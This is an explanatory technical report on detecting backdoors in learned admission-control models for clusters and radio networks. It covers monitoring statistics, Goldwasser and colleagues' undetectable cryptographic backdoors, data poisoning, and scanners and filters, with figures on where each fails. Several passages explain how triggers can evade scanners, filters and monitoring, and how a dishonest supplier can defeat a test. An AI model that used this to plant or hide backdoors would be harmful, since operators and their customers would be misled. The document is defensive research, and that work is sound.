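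It can be just as hard to tell whether an acceptance is a mistake. In the ten-slot cluster, whether to accept a $1 basic job when seven slots are busy depends on the rate of premium requests. At six an hour, accepting the job costs an expected $1.17 in lost premium income, which is more than the job pays. At five an hour, the expected cost is only 76 cents, so accepting is right. Counting requests for an hour would not reveal which rate applies, since counts from four to eight are common at either rate.

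The operator of such a simple cluster could calculate the correct policy and check every decision against it. Operators train models largely because they cannot do this for a real service, where sizes, durations and demand all vary. Some good policies, possibly including the edge controller of Fox and colleagues, also make random choices, so the same request can receive different answers in the same state. A pattern across many decisions is less likely to be due to chance, but it takes time to collect.

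### How long monitoring takes

In the ten-slot cluster, one triggered basic job an hour cost the operator 15 cents an hour and raised the share of premium requests that had no slot available from 4.3% to 7.9%.

Without the attack, the cluster accepts about 5.74 premium jobs an hour at $5 each. If the number accepted follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, its variance is also 5.74. Hourly revenue then has a standard deviation of 5 × √5.74, or about $12, and the average over n hours has a standard error of 12/√n. A common threshold for taking a difference seriously is two standard errors. The 15-cent fall reaches it when

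2 × 12/√n = 0.15, so n = (24/0.15)² ≈ 26,000 hours.

That is about three years. The calculation also assumes that the operator knows the healthy average exactly. Even after three years, the measured fall would still be below the threshold about half the time, by chance.

Refusals reveal the attack much sooner. After n premium requests, the standard error of the share refused is √(0.043 × 0.957/n). The rise of 3.6 percentage points equals two standard errors after about 130 requests, which arrive in a little less than a day. Of those, a healthy cluster would refuse five or six and the attacked one about ten.

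The one-day figure assumes that each request's outcome is independent, but refusals cluster. Just after a refusal, all ten slots are busy. The chance that another premium request arrives before any job finishes is 6/(6 + 10), so the next request is refused 37.5% of the time instead of 4.3%. By exact calculation, the variance of this cluster's refusal rate is about 3.2 times what it would be if outcomes were independent. The operator therefore needs about 420 requests, which takes three days instead of one.

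*Simulation run length planning for stochastic loss models* derives approximate formulas for this variance in systems with many servers, to predict how long a simulation must run. It also reports that larger systems spend a greater share of the run settling after an empty start. For the same reason, an operator who restarts an empty cluster after a model update would have to discard the first hours of measurements.

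Limited capacity has the opposite effect on revenue. A full cluster cannot accept a burst of customers, so accepted jobs are spaced more evenly than a Poisson distribution implies. This reduces the 26,000 hours to about 19,000, which is still more than two years.

Both tests take longer when demand varies. If premium demand varies independently from day to day with a standard deviation of 10%, the revenue test takes about five years and the refusal test about four days.

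Monitoring for longer does not help distinguish the attack from a lasting change in demand or price. If premium demand rose from six to seven requests an hour, the refusal rate would rise from 4.3% to 7.9% without any attack, because the offered load would be the same as with the triggered jobs. A fall in premium demand of less than 1%, or a price cut of half a percent, would cost the operator 15 cents an hour, the same as the attack.

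Retraining gives the operator another innocent explanation for a backdoor's effects, because an update that introduced a backdoor would also make many harmless changes to the model's decisions. Retraining also limits the evidence about each version. If the model changes every week, each version leaves 168 hours of evidence, which is enough for the refusal test but less than a hundredth of what the revenue test needs.

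To detect wrong acceptances, the operator should compare the premium refusal rate across periods with similar demand. Wrong refusals can show up in either the premium refusal rate or revenue. If the model turned away one premium request in six, it would refuse about 26 of a day's 144 premium requests instead of six, and the fall in revenue would reach two standard errors in about 33 hours.

Totals are much less useful when the backdoor targets one small customer. If that customer sends one in every sixty premium requests and the model refuses them all, the overall refusal rate rises only to about 5.6%, and the change takes around three weeks to reach two standard errors. The customer's own record is more informative, since two refusals on separate days would occur by chance only 0.2% of the time. But if 1,000 customers each sent two requests, about two would be refused twice by chance.

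### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that examining the model itself can also fail to reveal a backdoor. They define a backdoor as having a secret key, which lets anyone who holds it flip the model's decision on any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key.

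If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), an attacker can add a backdoor to any model that is hard to detect from the model's inputs and decisions alone. The attacker adds a routine that checks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. When one part of the input is a valid signature of another part, the routine overrides the model's decision. On all other inputs the model behaves as before, so a tester who can only submit inputs and read the decisions would have to forge a signature to see any difference.

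Further training may not remove this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves the network unchanged. However, someone who inspects the model's structure may notice the signature check.

The second result holds even if the tester has every weight and all the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. For networks that use cosine functions, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, it assumes that a faint pattern in a few variables is hard to find in noisy data. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

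Kim said in IEEE Spectrum's *Undetectable Backdoors Plantable In Any Machine-Learning Algorithm* that the backdoors would escape even detection strategies not yet developed. The claim applies to these constructions under the stated assumptions, and most practical backdoors differ from them.

Many admission models have inputs too small to hide a key in. The signature proof requires an input longer than the signature, but a request with 64 possible memory sizes, 48 job lengths and 16 values of a third field has only 49,152 combinations, which fit in 16 bits. For the ten-slot cluster, an operator could submit every combination at every level of occupancy, about 540,000 inputs, and list the decisions. A single "accept" surrounded by refusals would stand out. A model that reads customers' prompts or a long history of requests would give an attacker more room to hide a key.

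The second result also does not extend to most networks, whose hidden layers are trained by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Attackers who only poison data face another limit. Goldwasser and colleagues had expected poisoning to leave detectable traces, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result. A backdoored model must contain a rule for recognising the trigger. If the model learned that rule only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn it too. Attackers therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

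Kaneko tested this on four language models, with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models distinguished triggered lists from others with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. When the trigger depended on all 16 positions, both accuracies were about 50%, no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the defender has examples already labelled as triggered or not, which an operator who has never seen the trigger does not have. It also does not cover attackers who edit a model's weights directly, as in the InfrectroRL attack described earlier.

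A backdoor that is undetectable in the finished model may still be visible during training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, 2025) repeats some training steps at several cloud providers and compares the resulting changes to the model. When half of the providers planted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of those providers. It relies on some providers being honest. Such a check would also have to cover the random numbers, because the second attack by Goldwasser and colleagues tampers with them.

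### Scanners that pass a backdoored model

Scanners can also miss backdoors that have no cryptographic protection. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers that users download and adapt through prompt learning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains a border of pixels to add to each image. The backdoor activates only when an image has both a learned prompt, such as this border, and the attacker's trigger, a small white square. On a standard set of everyday images, the adapted models gave the attacker's chosen answer for about 98–99% of triggered images. Before adaptation, the trigger had no more effect than on a clean model.

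The researchers ran three detectors on six backdoored models. Neural Cleanse and ABS, which try to reconstruct a trigger, rated all six as clean. MNTD, a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models, flagged both models of one design but mostly missed the four models of the other two designs.

Three other defences, NAD, CLP and D-BR, try to remove a backdoor. The attack still largely worked after NAD. The researchers tried CLP and D-BR on only one model. CLP stopped the attack but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. D-BR reduced accuracy even more and did not stop the attack.

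Dormancy before adaptation cannot explain why Neural Cleanse and ABS failed. According to Yang and colleagues' paper, the researchers ran the detectors on the adapted models, with the prompt already in place. Only the trigger was missing, and both tools are designed to search for triggers. Yang and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the detection failures to the double condition, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* likewise says that the clean scan results covered the period before activation.

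All these tests used image classifiers, and Help Net Security notes that there is no record of the attack in deployed systems. Nobody seems to have run the same scanners on an admission model. The trigger described earlier, which combines a load condition with a kind of request, is a plausible counterpart to the double condition. If an operator scanned a model with that trigger using only inputs from a quiet cluster, the load condition would never be met, and the model could pass the scan no matter how many kinds of request it included.

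## Checking the training data and the model before deployment

An operator who trained an admission model can search the training log for poisoned entries. An operator who bought or downloaded the model may have only a program that takes a request and the state of the system and returns a decision. Some checks work on the log, others work on the finished model, and a few require the operator to watch or repeat the training.

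Researchers built most of these checks for image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs and often ten or more classes. An admission model chooses between two decisions and may have only a handful of inputs. Some of the checks don't work on such a model, but its small size also makes it much easier to search.

### Poisoned entries in the log

A neural network converts each input into a series of intermediate numbers, or activations, before it reaches a decision. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes activation clustering, in which the defender groups the training data by activations, identifies the poisoned group and leaves it out of training. Two entries may both carry the label "accept", but the model accepts the poisoned one because of the trigger and the honest one because there is room, so their activations should differ.

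The method needs the data the trainer actually used. Jia points out that a client who outsources training cannot be sure of having it, because a dishonest trainer can add poisoned examples without showing them to the client. Some newer attacks are also designed to make the activations of poisoned and honest examples look alike.

Even with the right log, unpoisoned acceptances have more than one cause. The model accepts a premium job even though the cluster is nearly full, and an economy job because the cluster is nearly empty. If 100 of the log's 80,000 acceptances were poisoned, using activation clustering to split them into two groups would be more likely to separate premium from economy jobs than to isolate the poisoned 0.125%. There seems to be no published test of activation clustering on an admission log, and it can't be used on decision trees, which have no activations.

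Another defence, designed for security classifiers, works with neural networks and gradient-boosted trees. It looks for dense groups of similar entries in a few selected features, scores the groups and sets aside the suspicious ones over several rounds. Its developers tested it on network-traffic and malware classifiers against two attacks that leave labels unchanged, and report that it countered them while keeping the models useful. A cloud customer who poisons the log by sending requests is in much the same position as those attackers.

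Dense groups should be easy to find when requests have few fields. The log of 100,000 requests described earlier has 3,072 equally common pairings of memory size and job length, so any one pairing appears about 33 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the attacker adds 100 poisoned entries with the same pairing, its count rises to about 133, which is 17 standard deviations above the average. With a third field in the trigger, the expected count falls to two, and 100 extra copies stand out even more. An attacker who chooses a rare trigger to escape held-out tests therefore makes the poisoned entries easier to find in the log.

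Real demand is much less even. A customer whose script submits the same job every night also leaves hundreds of identical entries, so repetition alone proves little. The operator can compare the decisions in a suspicious group with those on similar requests at the same load. In the earlier example, the log lists 92% of the requests with the trigger as accepted, but the operator had accepted only two of the ten honest ones.

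This comparison would miss a customer who sends the poisoned requests when the cluster is almost empty, because accepting them is correct at that load. The operator could still remove the whole group from the training data, retrain the model and see which decisions change. If the requests were legitimate, the new model has lost its only examples of a rare kind of job. Zhao and colleagues' stability-based defence for edge servers has the same drawback.

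A trigger made of several requests is harder to find this way. Each job in the four-job pattern that Yu and colleagues used against a cloud scheduler looks ordinary on its own, so the operator would have to group runs of consecutive requests instead of single entries. Checking the log cannot reveal a backdoor that someone planted by editing the model's weights.

### Two values have no outlier

Neural Cleanse, one of the scanners that judged the backdoored models clean in the *BadBone* tests, needs only the model and a few correctly labelled inputs. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to that class. Because a trigger is a shortcut to the target class, the change for that class should be unusually small.

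Neural Cleanse takes the median size over all classes and measures how far each class's size lies from it. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is the unit for judging outliers. Statisticians usually multiply it by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose size is more than two units from the median.

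Suppose a model with ten classes has a backdoor, and the search finds a change of size 20 for the target class and sizes of 80, 85, 90 and so on up to 120 for the other nine. The median is 97.5 and the median absolute deviation is 12.5, or about 18.5 after scaling. The target class lies 77.5 from the median, which gives an index of 4.2, above the threshold of 2. No other class exceeds 1.3.

An admission model gives only two sizes, a for "accept" and b for "refuse". Their median is the midpoint, (a + b)/2, and both lie the same distance from it, |a − b|/2. The median of two equal distances is that same distance, so the index for both decisions is

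(|a − b|/2) / (1.4826 × |a − b|/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67.

When a model has only two outputs, admit and reject, the sizes of the two reconstructed triggers cancel out of Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. The index is 0.67 whether the sizes are 20 and 100 or 1 and 1,000,000, and without the scaling factor it is 1. (If the two sizes are equal, the index is undefined.) Because the index can never reach 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor, a clean result from Neural Cleanse on an admission model gives no information about whether the model has one.

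Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) note in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that scanners that look for an outlier among the classes do not apply when there are only two. An operator could instead set a fixed limit on the size of the change, but Xiang and colleagues found that a suitable limit depended on the kind of data. Larger images, for instance, gave larger changes for both clean and backdoored classes.

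Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, look for a different sign and need no clean inputs. Their method does not reconstruct a trigger. For each class c, it searches all possible inputs for the one on which the model prefers c by the widest margin:

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − the largest g_k(x) among the other classes]

Here g_c(x) is the model's raw score for class c on input x. Poisoned examples all contain the same pattern, and the model tends to learn it too strongly, which gives the target class an unusually large margin. The method sets the largest margin aside, fits a probability distribution to the rest and calculates how likely a margin that large would be in a clean model. It raises an alarm if the probability is below 5%.

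Wang and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Depending on the attack, it detected 77–100% of the backdoored models. It also flagged four of 30 clean models (13%), although the threshold should in theory flag only 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute such false alarms to the small number of margins, since ten classes leave only nine for estimating the distribution. Neural Cleanse flagged 13 of the same 30 clean models.

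When a model chooses between only two decisions, setting aside the larger margin leaves one. A single margin is not enough to estimate how much margins normally vary, so the calculation cannot be done. Wang and colleagues report no two-class test in their main experiments, but this limitation follows directly from their procedure.

Comparing the two margins directly would not help either, because they can differ widely in a clean admission model. Suppose the raw scores for the two-slot cluster described earlier are the expected revenue from each decision. Accepting a $100 premium job into the empty cluster reduces expected future revenue by about $25, so the margin is about $75. The largest margin for refusal is only $12, for an economy job that would take the last slot. The margin for "accept" is much larger because premium jobs pay well.

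The operator could compare the margins with those of clean models trained for the same task. Wang and colleagues did this for an attack that targeted every class, which also leaves no normal classes for comparison. With ten clean models as the reference, the margins separated backdoored classes from clean ones almost perfectly. An admission model can be small enough for an operator to train dozens of references in simulation. But Wang and colleagues observe that a defender who has a clean model for the task could use that model instead. The comparison makes sense mainly if the supplied model earns more than the references, perhaps because its vendor had better data.

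In *MM-BD*, clean models trained on very unbalanced data also caused false alarms. This matters for admission models because an admission log may contain several times as many acceptances as refusals. Wang and colleagues warn that their search may work poorly on categorical fields, such as a job's priority class, because it changes the inputs in small continuous steps. They suggest using a genetic algorithm instead, which tries combinations and keeps altering the best ones. With few fields, the exhaustive check described earlier would be simpler.

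Passing such a scan is also weaker evidence that a model is clean when the supplier controlled the training. Wang and colleagues built a backdoored model to defeat their own test, which flags models with a p-value below 0.05. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, and the model passed with a p-value of 0.34. Jia found that a dishonest trainer could evade Neural Cleanse with a simple change to the training settings.

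### Judging each decision separately

Xiang and colleagues test each decision separately, so their method doesn't need an outlier. To test "accept", the defender would collect requests that the model refuses and find the smallest change that gets each one accepted. The defender would then apply each change to the other refused requests and measure the share that the model now accepts. Xiang and colleagues call the average of these shares expected transferability (ET). An ET above one half indicates a backdoor.

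The threshold comes from a short argument. Pick two refused requests at random. Let M be the probability that the change found for each one also flips the other, and let N be the probability that neither change flips the other request. In the remaining cases, only one of the two changes works on the other request, and each direction is equally likely. Therefore

ET = M + (1 − M − N)/2 = 1/2 + (M − N)/2.

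In a clean image classifier, a tiny change tailored to one picture rarely works on another, so N is large and ET is below one half. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger is a small change that works on nearly every picture, so M is large and ET is above one half. This threshold does not depend on image size or model design.

Xiang and colleagues turned six image collections into two-class problems and trained 250 backdoored classifiers and 145 clean ones. Using 20 clean images per class, their method detected the backdoor and identified every target class in 239 of the 250 backdoored classifiers. The version of the method that searches for faint changes spread over the image raised no false alarms, while the version that searches for small patches flagged 14 of the 145 clean classifiers. The researchers tested each backdoored classifier with the version that suited its attack, but an operator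 would not know the attack and would have to run both.

These results may not carry over to an admission model, because a small change can legitimately flip many decisions. Suppose a clean model refuses basic jobs when seven, eight or nine slots are busy, and that refusals are equally common at each level. Lowering the occupancy by one slot flips every refusal at seven, lowering it by two also flips those at eight, and lowering it by three flips them all. On average, the smallest change that flips one refusal also flips (1/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or two thirds, of the others. This score is above one half, so the test would report a backdoor in a model that works correctly.

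The operator can forbid the search to alter the occupancy, since a customer does not write that input. But changing a basic job to a premium one would still flip most refusals, and asking for less memory would flip many. It is more useful to look for changes that turn a refusal into an acceptance without a good reason. For example, increasing the memory and time requested at the same price should seldom make a sound policy more likely to accept. An operator could search for violations of this rule, although a clean model will have some too, because training is never perfect. Nobody seems to have tried this on a backdoored admission model.

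DeBackdoor, a method by Popovic and colleagues, also scores each possible target class separately, so in principle it can handle a model with only two decisions. It needs the model's output scores and a few clean inputs, but not the model's weights. The defender first describes a general type of trigger, such as a patch of any pattern, size and position. DeBackdoor then starts with a random trigger of that type and makes thousands of small changes to it. It keeps each change that makes the trigger work better, and sometimes one that makes it work worse, so that the search does not get stuck. If it finds a trigger with a very high success rate, typically above 95%, it reports a backdoor.

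Success rates move in jumps, because a small improvement in the trigger may not flip any decision. The search therefore uses a smoothed version:

smoothed rate = average over the inputs x of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

In this formula, δ(x) is the model's score for the target class on the triggered input minus the highest score for any other class, and λ controls the amount of smoothing. Popovic and colleagues define the scores as probabilities and found that λ = 0.6 worked best. With probabilities and that value of λ, the smoothed rate could not exceed 65%, yet they report values up to 99.9%. They may have used the model's raw scores instead. Anyone who applies the method to a new kind of model would first have to settle which scores to use.

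On four image collections, with patches, blended patterns and colour filters as triggers, DeBackdoor detected between 74% and 100% of the backdoored models and flagged at most 4% of the clean ones. It did worse on a separate set of models that read handwritten digits. Some triggers in that set covered 10 × 10 pixels of a 28 × 28 image, or 13% of it, which is enough to change the digit itself, so the search found triggers with success rates close to 100% even in clean models.

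In an admission model with five input fields, a single field is 20% of the input. Finding a change that reliably produces "accept" is very weak evidence of a backdoor, because raising the price class might do the same in any good model. The operator has to compare the effect with what a sensible policy would do.

The operator should also change how DeBackdoor counts successes. Popovic and colleagues include inputs that already belong to the target class, which makes little difference when a model has many classes and the trigger works nearly every time. But if an admission model already accepts 80% of ordinary requests, a trigger that flips only three quarters of the refusals gets a success rate of 95%. The operator should test for an "accept" backdoor only on requests that the model refuses, and for a "refuse" backdoor only on those it accepts.

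With these changes, an operator could test all 3,072 pairings of memory size and job length by writing each into 32 refused requests and checking fewer than 100,000 decisions. The 32 requests should cover different loads, in case the trigger works only at some of them. Testing sequences of requests takes more work. Ten types of request form a million sequences of six requests, which a small model could still handle, but ten billion sequences of ten.

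DeBackdoor finds only the types of trigger that the defender describes. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which needs an updated list of threats. The operator would have to think of the arrival pattern or the narrow load condition before DeBackdoor could search for it. Model scanners also cannot be expected to find the cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, unless the input is small enough to check completely.

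### Models trained on rewards

A model trained by reinforcement learning may react to a trigger over several later decisions, so testing one input at a time can miss the effect. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) proposes searching for behaviour that lowers the model's later reward. To apply this to an admission model, the operator could train a second model in a simulator to send sequences of requests, rewarding the second model when the admission model's revenue falls.

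Such a search would also find sequences that harm a clean model. In the flooding and web-server experiments, fake high-priority requests and short bursts reduced service to real customers without any backdoor. The operator would therefore also have to run each sequence against a trusted policy, which could be a simple threshold rule, and look for sequences that do much more damage to the model under test.

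In a simulator, the operator can replay exactly the same customers with and without the suspicious sequence. Most of the random variation in revenue then cancels out, so a loss of a few cents per job becomes visible after far fewer jobs than in live monitoring. The search would still miss a backdoor that causes almost no loss of revenue, such as one that admits a basic job when most slots are free.

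In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest monitoring the training process. They measured the sharpness of the loss landscape, or how steeply the model's training error rises when its weights change slightly. During an attack, the model has to learn a strong reaction to a signal it rarely encounters, usually from a few examples with large false rewards. This causes sudden, local changes in the weights and a sharper landscape.

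The researchers compared normal and poisoned training on nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a robot hop. They used four attacks, including TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets. Poisoning widened the range between the highest and lowest sharpness by 635%. It also roughly doubled the range of the weights' size, and widened the range of a third measure, how varied the model's internal representations are, by 19%.

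A few extreme values could produce most of the increase in range, so some poisoned models may be no sharper than some clean ones. The figure gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Ma and colleagues present sharpness as a promising sign but did not build a detector. They name two obstacles: normal sharpness varies widely between tasks, and other causes of abnormal sharpness are poorly understood. In admission control, a sudden change in demand during training might be one such cause.

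Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks flatter loss landscapes, can also hide the signal. It reduced the sharpness caused by the attacks to about 2% of its former level but did not remove the backdoors. When the attacker added the backdoor to an already trained robot controller, the method raised the average attack success rate from 18% to 33%. A vendor might use this method for ordinary reasons, so a flat landscape does not show that a model is clean.

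An operator who trains the same admission model every week can judge its sharpness better than one who checks a single model, because the task and training settings stay the same and past runs give a normal range. But if a poisoned log was already in use when those runs began, its effects would be part of that range. An operator who receives only the finished model cannot see how sharpness changed during training.

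### Repeating the training

An operator who outsources training can use Jia's replication method, which identified 99.6% of the malicious providers in the test mentioned earlier. The operator divides training into short stretches of a fixed number of steps. For randomly chosen stretches, the operator sends the same starting model, data and settings to several providers and measures how much the returned models differ.

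Honest providers return different models because the order of the data, random alterations of training examples and small differences in hardware all affect the result. Over a short stretch of training, these differences stay small, so the honest models are close together. A provider that also trains a backdoor has to move the weights in a different direction, which puts its model outside the group.

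The client does not need to know what the trigger looks like or how many classes the model has, so the method would suit an admission model with two decisions. Jia tested it on image and language models against several kinds of attack and found that it remained accurate with as few as three providers. The method assumes that the providers do not cooperate and that malicious ones do not plant the same backdoor. Otherwise, two malicious providers out of three could return similar models and make the honest provider's model look like the outlier.

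Checking only some of the stretches limits the extra training. If the client sends one stretch in ten to two extra providers, total training rises by 20%. A provider who tampers with 20 stretches then has a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that the client checks none of them. The client can lower this chance by checking a larger share of the stretches.

The comparison does not protect against a poisoned operator log, because every honest provider would learn the backdoor from the same entries and their models would agree. The method also compares supervised training runs, in which all providers use the same fixed examples. In reinforcement learning where models collect their own experience, even models from honest runs could make different decisions early on, learn from different data as a result, and diverge quickly. Training on recorded decisions would avoid much of this divergence.

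### Asking why a request was accepted

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology have studied how to explain the decisions of a learned slice-admission agent. Such explanations could expose some backdoors, although the researchers did not test for them. Many explanation methods estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, for example by changing one input and measuring how the model's score changes.

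When a clean model rejects an economy job because only one slot is left, the explanation should point mainly to the load and the price. If a backdoored model accepts such a job because of a trigger, the explanation should instead point to the memory size and the job length. An engineer who saw this would have good reason to test that pairing on other requests. Explanations can also show that a model depends on a field with no obvious bearing on cost, such as a label that the customer chooses.

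However, the engineer can see the trigger's effect only by explaining a decision in which the trigger was present. Like held-out tests, a random sample of requests is likely to miss a rare trigger, and the trigger would barely change an average over all decisions. The engineer would do better to select decisions that look costly to the provider, such as accepting low-paying jobs when the cluster was nearly full.

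Explanations that change one input at a time can miss a trigger that pairs a particular memory size with a particular job length, even if the engineer examines thousands of ordinary requests. When a request contains neither value, changing one input never creates the pair. In a triggered request, changing either input breaks the pair and reverses the decision, so both inputs appear important. An engineer who also changes inputs two at a time could find the trigger from ordinary requests, but this takes far more queries to the model.

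## Detecting the backdoor in service and limiting the damage

An operator who finds no backdoor before deployment can still look for one in service, because the trigger must reach the model to do harm. The operator can also set limits that apply whatever the model decides, to bound the damage from a missed trigger.

### Removing what normal operation never produces

*ORAN-DEFEND* describes a filter that sits between a network's measurements and a model that the operator can run but not inspect or retrain. The model used in its tests takes eight radio measurements, such as data rates, error rates and signal strength, from each of the last 20 time steps, so each input is a list of 160 numbers. Like an admission model, it has two possible decisions, but one maintains service quality and the other degrades it.

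The operator first runs the model somewhere free of triggers, such as a closed test cell, and records its inputs. Radio measurements tend to change together (when the signal weakens, errors rise and the data rate falls), so clean inputs vary mostly along a few of the 160 possible directions. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds these directions and ranks them by how much the inputs vary along each. The researchers kept the top 20, which define the "safe subspace".

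The filter then handles each new input in four steps:

1. Subtract the average clean input.
2. Split what remains into a part inside the safe subspace and a part outside it.
3. Add the average back to the inside part and give the result to the model.
4. Measure the length of the outside part, called the residual, and raise an alarm if it is larger than 99% of the residuals in the clean runs.

Suppose, for example, that a model reads only occupancy and the recent request rate, scaled so that they are always equal in normal operation. The safe subspace is the line on which they are equal, and the filter replaces both values with their average. If the true state is (1, 1), a trigger that adds (2, −2) produces (3, −1), which the filter restores to (1, 1), with a residual of 2.8. A trigger that adds (2, 2) produces (3, 3), which passes through unchanged with a residual of 0. A trigger that adds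 (2, 0) produces (3, 1), which the filter changes to (2, 2), so the model receives two values that are each too high by 1.

The share of a trigger Δ that lies outside the safe subspace is

η = length of the outside part of Δ / length of Δ.

In the three examples, η is 1, 0 and 0.71. The filter removes the trigger completely only when η = 1.

*ORAN-DEFEND* tests four attacks on recorded data from the Colosseum testbed: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept, which plants false experiences in the memory a model learns from. When the triggers were confined to the outside directions, the filter recovered all of the lost reward and prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful actions. A randomly chosen triggered input had a larger residual than a randomly chosen clean one 98–100% of the time. However, the researchers built these triggers to satisfy η = 1, so the algebra made success very likely.

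They also tested triggers that imitate a bad connection, with low data rates and high error rates, without confining them to the outside directions.

| Attack | Share of the trigger outside the safe subspace (η) | Lost reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Another comparison in the same paper gives only 7.5% for SleeperNets. For the three attacks that the filter failed to stop, the alarm was little better than chance. Some triggered inputs had smaller residuals than clean ones because a fake bad connection resembles a real one.

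An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce clean inputs, can learn nonlinear patterns. It recovered at least 94% of the lost reward for all four attacks. A separate classifier distinguished triggered from clean inputs perfectly, but it had learned from examples of both, and an operator who has never seen the trigger has no triggered examples to train on.

### What the guarantee covers

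*ORAN-DEFEND* builds on a method by Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, with enough clean data, the filtered model under attack loses at most

L/(1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

in value compared with the best policy. D is the number of inputs and d the number of directions kept, so the λ terms are the variances of clean inputs along the discarded directions. L limits how quickly the model's action probabilities can change as its inputs change, and γ is the discount factor. The error ε comes from estimating the safe subspace from a sample, and it shrinks as the operator collects more clean data.

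The proof adds up three possible losses. The first term is the loss of genuine information from discarding directions. The trigger adds no loss because the proof assumes that it lies entirely outside the safe subspace, so the filter removes it. The last term, ε, comes from the slight difference between the estimated subspace and the true one.

The bound is too loose to be useful to an operator. With γ = 0.99, as in the *ORAN-DEFEND* tests, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the first term is informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01. The guarantee also does not cover a model with continuous inputs that switches abruptly from "accept" to "refuse" at a threshold, because such a model has no finite L.

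Bharti and colleagues used as one trigger a byte in a boxing game's memory that is always zero in normal play. In admission control, the equivalent would be a request field that honest customers always leave blank. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tried a less conspicuous trigger in the game Breakout, a missing wall tile whose position looks plausible but is practically impossible under the game's rules. The filter did not restore the model's performance, and changing the number of directions made little difference.

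A trigger made of normal load values could pass through an admission filter in the same way, because the filter responds to unusual directions, not to rare points within the normal range. One example is the load condition described earlier, exactly 37 streams of one class and 12 of another. If the two counts vary independently, normal operation covers the whole plane of possible counts and leaves no direction outside it. The same is true of the unusual pairing of memory size and job length, since each value is common on its own.

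Filtering can also distort genuine requests. In the radio tests, the trigger was a false measurement, so removing it brought the input closer to the truth. But when a customer triggers a backdoor with a real job, the values are true, and a filter that changes them makes the model decide on a different job from the one submitted.

Vyas and colleagues propose monitoring the model's internal activations instead. They recorded the normal range of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes of a simple navigation game and raised an alarm when too many neurons left their range. The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The researchers chose it from 720 combinations of range and threshold by comparing their results on triggered episodes, which an operator could not do for an unknown trigger. The operator would also need access to the activations.

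### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests carry the trigger, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. With the 92% detection rate and 3% false-alarm rate that Vyas and colleagues report for whole episodes, the figure would be 24%.

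A 1% share of triggered requests is high for a backdoor. The pairing of memory size and job length appears by accident only 33 times in 100,000 requests, or 0.033%. If an attacker added no more requests with that pairing, the same detector would flag about 31 triggered requests and 5,000 others, so only about one alarm in 160 would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean request in 3,200.

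The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does next. Reviewing 5,000 alarms a day at one minute each would take more than 80 hours of work daily. Automatic refusal is quick but turns away legitimate customers. In the ten-slot cluster described earlier, mistakenly refusing 5% of premium requests would cost about $1.19 an hour, roughly eight times the 15 cents lost to one triggered basic job an hour. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would cost 23 cents an hour, still more than the loss from the triggered job.

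*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes pairing detectors with mitigation units that apply responses set by policy while the network is running. A cheap response for admission control would be to let a simple written rule decide the flagged requests. A false alarm would then cost money only when the rule made a worse decision than the model would have.

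Counting alarms per customer also helps. If a customer sends 20 clean requests and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of five or more false alarms is about 0.3%. A customer who puts the trigger in all 20 requests would cause about 19 alarms. But the errors may not be independent, since a customer with unusual but legitimate jobs could cause a false alarm with every request.

### Asking a second model or a written rule

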